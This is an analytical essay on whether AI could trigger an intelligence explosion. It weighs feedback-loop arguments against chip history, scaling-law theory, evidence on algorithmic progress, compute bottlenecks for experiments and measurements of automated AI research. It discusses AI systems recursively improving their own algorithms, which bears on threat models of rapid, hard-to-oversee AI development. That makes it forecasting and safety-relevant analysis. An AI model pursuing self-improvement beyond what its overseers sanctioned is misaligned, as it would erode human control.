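In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much additional thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons appear after a delay, and without that delay the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. How fast a feedback loop grows therefore depends on its delays as well as its returns.

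One argument for a fizzle, where k is below 1, is that most problems become exponentially harder, so doubling the effort adds only a fixed amount of progress. Yudkowsky objects that chips did not follow this pattern, because Intel increased its research exponentially and computing power grew even faster. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, transistor density also rose far faster than research effort.

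In the same figures, each doubling also takes about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. That would make little difference to the feedback loop in Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where imaginary engineers run on their own chips and think twice as fast after every doubling. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the second takes 24 × 1.14 / 2, or about 14 months, and the third about 8. The infinite series adds up to about 56 months, compared with 48 if the difficulty did not rise.

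The speed of the researchers matters more. Denser chips no longer run much faster, so a doubling might provide twice as many researchers instead of faster ones, and some would duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers do only 1.4 times as much useful work, and each doubling still needs 14 per cent more work than the last, the whole series of doublings takes about 129 months. Yudkowsky expects faster minds to help more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to help even more.

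A delay that does not shrink limits how much progress can speed up. If engineers spend 4 months of each 24-month doubling waiting for wafers, no doubling can take less than 4 months, so progress can become at most six times as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that faster engineers would also need faster tools and instruments.

The loop also works only if better hardware produces better thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that machine intelligence was doubling every 18 months, in step with hardware. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that fifty years of hardware growth brought much smaller gains in intelligence. Chess supports him, since exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the number of moves an unchanged program can look ahead. His objection is about making machines smarter,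 so it has less force against a machine that is as smart as a person and simply runs faster.

Kurzweil did not expect Moore's law to speed up. Around 2001 Yudkowsky asked him why his chart continued at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. But the rate would stay constant only if chips got harder to improve exactly as fast as their designers got smarter, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that. He compares the mistake to one the economist Robert Lucas identified in the 1970s. Economists had found a stable relation between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Moore's law likewise describes what happened with human engineers, and may not hold when the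 designers are much smarter.

### Four combinations with different speeds

Neither the scientific-understanding account nor the trial-and-error account leads to a single forecast for AI. For example, suppose an advance takes people 100 days of thinking plus a series of trials run one after another, and an AI thinks 100 times as fast. The advance needs 2 trials with good theory and 50 without it. A quick trial takes a tenth of a day and a slow one takes 60 days.

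| Source of advances | Trials | People | AI | Speed-up | Pace to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Cheap | 100 days | 1.2 days | 84-fold | Extremely fast, but with stalls when a discovery is missing |
| Theory | Costly | 220 days | 121 days | 1.8-fold | Large steps with long waits for confirmation |
| Trial and error | Cheap | 105 days | 6 days | 18-fold | Fast and fairly smooth |
| Trial and error | Costly | 3,100 days | 3,001 days | 1.03-fold | Slow and steady, limited by laboratories and factories |

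In this example, trial and error gains about ten times as much from AI when its trials take few resources as theory does when its trials take many. The resources a trial takes can therefore matter more than whether theory guides it, so the belief that chips improved by trial and error is not reason enough alone to expect slow progress in AI.

An AI might also choose its trials better, which is the most natural way for greater intelligence to help where theory is weak. If it needed only 10 of the slow trials instead of 50, the time in the last row would fall to 601 days, a fivefold speed-up.

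The rows for theory are more optimistic than they look, because they assume that thinking is enough to produce a theory, when often somebody has to make a surprising measurement first. Bardeen proposed surface states only after Shockley's amplifier had failed, and a faster physicist would still have needed that result. This explains how Yudkowsky can agree with Allen and Greaves that understanding is central but disagree with them about how fast AI will improve. Allen and Greaves expect people to need decades to make the discoveries, while Yudkowsky expects a machine to make them quickly from evidence that is already available or easy to get.

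### Whether chips are a fair guide

People study the history of chips because chips improved so much. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and ignored technologies that didn't fit his law. A forecaster in 1960 who extrapolated from passenger aircraft, then one of the most impressive cases of rapid progress, would have been badly wrong about speed, since most airliners today fly no faster than the jets of that time. Even Farmer and Lafond, who set out to study many technologies, kept only those that were clearly improving.

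The choice of comparison can determine the forecast. Kurzweil compares AI to Moore's law and predicts a steady exponential. Allen and Greaves compare it to neuroscience and predict irregular progress. Hanson compares it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and in 2008 he suggested that the economy might next start doubling somewhere between weekly and monthly. Yudkowsky argues that when people each find a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for any of the comparisons to be reliable. He prefers to model causes, though he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

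Drug discovery is a useful contrast because it has involved plenty of trial and error, with disappointing results. By the 1990s companies had robots that could test huge numbers of compounds in laboratory dishes. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs explain part of this. Another likely reason is that the cheap laboratory tests don't measure whether a compound works in patients. A compound can work well in a dish and still fail in patients, and finding that out takes years.

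Suppose one compound in 100,000 would make a good drug, and a laboratory test passes all the good ones and 1 per cent of the bad ones. Out of a million compounds, it passes 10 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones. If a cheaper test let a company screen ten million compounds, it would pass ten times as many of each, and the company would still have to examine about a thousand candidates for every success. A test that passed only 0.1 per cent of the bad compounds would cut that to about a hundred. In a case like this, making the test more accurate helps more than making it cheaper.

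Chipmakers had an easier problem because they can measure directly whether a finished transistor switches quickly and leaks little, although slow failures take longer to detect. AlphaGo Zero's problem was easier still because it could play millions of games against itself in a few days, and the rules of Go determined who won each one. An AI that has to discover a drug or a better chip process can run digital trials just as quickly, but it can learn from them only what the simulator gets right.

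## Whether AI research itself runs on theory or experiment

The history of chips is a guide to AI only if AI researchers find improvements in a similar way. In 2013 Hanson pointed out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms, the methods programs use to solve problems, seemed to have improved at roughly the same rate. This was odd, because huge companies coordinate to make chips, while many small groups work on algorithms and copy one another. Hanson thought the coincidence needed a common cause.

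### Hanson's puzzle

Part of his evidence came from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey published later that year. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, around half of them from hardware. Some planning and scheduling programs had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

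The coincidence is weaker than it looks. Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have already improved a lot, and she learned of the planning programs through such writing. Competitions are less biased, and in those for programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by only 5 to 15 per cent a year, compared with 41 per cent for a doubling every two years.

Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, describes a larger survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT of the history of 113 families of algorithms. On large problems, 43 per cent of the families improved at least as fast as Moore's law, and the rest more slowly. The rates varied so much that there may be no common rate to explain.

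The two surveys also differ on how steady progress is. Grace found fairly smooth improvement from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent steps. Sherry and Thompson measured the longest time an algorithm could take, which a mathematician can prove without running it. Grace measured performance in practice, where many small adjustments add up. AI is closer to Grace's cases, because nobody can prove in advance how well a new network design will perform.

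Hanson favored the explanation that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need good hardware to explore them. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that help only on large machines. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000n. The first is faster for problems smaller than 1,000, but at a size of a million the second is a thousand times faster.

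He drew two predictions from this. Chips were still getting better at doing many steps at once, but no longer much better at doing one step after another, so parallel algorithms should keep improving while progress on step-by-step algorithms slows. Once parallel hardware also improves more slowly, progress on parallel algorithms should slow too. Language models are a good place to look for both effects, because researchers can measure fairly exactly what extra computation achieves.

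### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word. Within one family of designs, loss falls with the computation C used in training according to a scaling law:

L = E + kC^(−α).

Some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find k and α by fitting the formula to many training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an α of 0.093 for small models, with E at 1.9. If such a model has a loss of 2.9, 1.0 of that is avoidable. Ten times the computation multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, so the loss falls to 2.71. Halving the avoidable part takes about 1,700 times the computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, using different data, found an exponent of 0.154 in 2022, which would reduce that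 to about 90 times.

An experience curve has the same form as an AI scaling law, with units produced in place of computation, and researchers obtained both by fitting a line to data. Dennard's scaling rules are also power laws, but Dennard derived the exponents from physics before IBM built the smaller transistor.

A scaling law fitted to flawed experiments can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a law which implied that developers with more computation should increase model size much faster than training data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's team had used small models, left some parameters (the models' adjustable numbers) out of its count, and kept one phase of training at a fixed length. Researchers found the mistake through more training runs, because no theory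 predicted the right answer.

### Attempts to derive the exponent

Physicists have been trying to derive scaling laws from theory, as Dennard did for transistors. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that data vary in fewer ways than their size suggests. A photograph of a turning head contains millions of numbers, but most of the change between pictures comes from a single quantity, the angle. Suppose the data vary in d dimensions, and a network with N parameters divides that space into about N patches. Each patch then has a width of about N^(−1/d). On a smooth surface, the squared error falls with the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

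Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on artificial tasks where they could vary d, and tested it on image classifiers and language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) added that the exponent depends on the data only in some conditions. When a network is close to the limit of infinite size or data, some errors shrink by whole-number powers whatever the data are like.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim the first theory that predicts an exponent for language models trained on real text. It covers the case where data, rather than computation or model size, limits performance. The argument has four steps:

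1. Words that are further apart in a text tell a reader less about each other. The correlation between words n places apart falls as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P words, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn from correlations only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which is n = P^(1/(2β)).
3. The next word becomes easier to predict when more of the preceding words are known. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).
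4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions were close to what Cagnetta and colleagues measured when they trained models on increasing amounts of text. They did not adjust any constant to improve the match. This is a much better result than that of IBM's early model of copper plating, which relied on fitted constants.

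This is still only partly a prediction made before the experiment. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because calculating it directly would require counting every possible sequence of words, which is impossible. Their models also used correlations over only a few tens of words, whereas commercial models train on trillions of words and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Developers had also been using scaling laws for about six years when this work appeared.

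Other theories produce similar curves from different assumptions. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and connects it to scaling laws through the growth of vocabulary. It doesn't explain why the uncertainty in language follows a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite researchers who obtained power laws from artificial data that contained no power laws. Predicting the shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence for a theory, much weaker than predicting the exponent.

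### How far theory guides practice

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such results are the beginnings of a real theory. They have an interest in saying so, since it is their own field. But they acknowledge that developers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error", and that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponent of a scaling law across realistic cases.

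One of their examples shows how experiment and theory have interacted. Training moves a network downhill on its loss in repeated steps. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηs). If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last, so textbook theory suggests that training should fail. In 2021 experimenters found that the curvature in several networks rose to about 2/η by itself and stayed there, while training continued to work. Theorists have since explained fairly well why it stays at that level, but they can't yet calculate how it rises in realistic networks.

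Theory has also produced rules similar to Dennard's. Theorists studied what happens as networks become infinitely wide and worked out how to change training settings as a network grows. Developers can therefore tune the settings on a small model, which takes less compute, and transfer them to a large one.

Simon and colleagues have one good reason for optimism that chip engineers lacked. Researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes during training, and they can record every number inside it. Fairchild's engineers had to discover the sodium in their transistors before they could explain how the transistors behaved. In AI the causes are all visible, but there are so many that researchers often have to run the training to find out the result.

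### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

Better designs let a model reach the same loss with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this algorithmic progress cut the computation needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for its sources by ablation, which means removing an improvement from a modern model and measuring how much more computation the model then needs.

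Gundlach and colleagues tested changes in how artificial neurons respond to their inputs, how the network represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers within a sensible range, and how the training steps work. Most improved efficiency by a factor of less than two, and some made almost no difference. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to the modern type of network, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so some of them probably helped with the same problems. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements that they could not test brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

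They suggest this is because some improvements help more at larger scales. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which processed text one word at a time. Google researchers then introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster as computation increased, so its advantage kept growing. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

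They extrapolated these lines to the training budgets of 2023, where the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data gave a 3.7-fold gain, and all the small changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

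The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted lines start at about a millionth of the 2023 computing budget. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent, the two large improvements still accounted for most of the progress.

This supports Hanson's idea that hardware drives algorithms, because the transformer works in parallel and much of its advantage appears only with a lot of computation. The same evidence partly supports Yudkowsky in his argument with Hanson about small innovations, since one design change mattered more than all the small ones combined. Small experiments are less likely to reveal such improvements, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small test could be very valuable at full scale. If computing budgets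 stop growing, researchers may discover fewer improvements and gain less from the ones they have.

It also makes extrapolating algorithmic progress unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that share the same modern design. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

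### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI research thus looks mostly like trial and error, but the trials vary widely in how much computation they need. Some take minutes on one chip, while others need a training run nearly as large as the one that produced the best existing model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of released models.

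Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that they are the bottleneck. Better researchers might learn as much from fewer runs by choosing and designing them more carefully. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computation becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computation per researcher. The usual formula for research output from computation K and researchers L, giving them equal weight, is

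F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises and computation stays the same.

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

So if σ is well below 1, even a vast number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from wages, staff numbers and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

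They then counted experiments instead of computation, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current models. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations are therefore consistent with both the first and last rows of the table.

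The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio in which OpenAI divided its computation between research and training in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

A better question may be how small an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If researchers can trust a test at a thousandth of full scale, the budget for one full-scale run pays for a thousand tests. Scaling laws and the rules for transferring settings both help make small tests reliable. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small tests are least reliable for the improvements that matter most.

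The answer affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this could happen only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find, even with a constant research effort. They consider this condition fairly implausible. Some models of an explosion leave out the possible shortage of computation for experiments. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking, and notes that such a shortage could still stop the explosion.

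### Whether AI progress is already feeding itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so r is 1. c measures how much more capable a model becomes when algorithms improve. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, c is about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

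They estimated u from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI improved productivity at all. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) is 1.09), which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is a company's report about its own product, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably much too high.

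However, the conclusion depends on the other numbers. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is included. If research effort still triples every year, the threshold is 42 per cent at the low end of that range and 7 per cent at the high end, which is below the average gain of 9 per cent per point. Recent gains could also have been larger than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19 per cent.

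In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They also don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

### What automated researchers have achieved

AI systems have done best at research where a computer can score each attempt with little computation. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found changes that cut the training time of its language models by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI companies' recent reports on their own models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

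Ideas that are easy to test can still fail, though. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, so anyone can score an idea by timing the training. According to a METR study described by the technology news site The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, or about 4 per cent per step. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, though it considers that number very uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement took nearly three years of one person's working time. Two leading contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, as one would expect if progress came through trial and error.

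METR then let six AI models continue from a version that people had already improved 78 times, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. The late starting point made the task much harder, because people had already found the easier improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, to measure what agents add when they mainly take the low-hanging fruit.

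AI companies report larger effects on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the code, then used chatbots for short pieces of it, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and the figure for decisions matters more if experiments are the bottleneck.

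The evidence on open-ended research is more mixed. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's ideas, though an idea that reviewers like can still fail when someone tries it. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects and found weaknesses in both the systems' judgment of what was worth doing and their ability to carry it out.

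If AI speeds up only the parts of research where ideas take little compute to test, progress could rise quickly and then stall because of the slower parts, much as faster chip engineers would still have to wait for test wafers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks such as making existing models run faster, and least with new architectures, where testing an idea can take a large training run.
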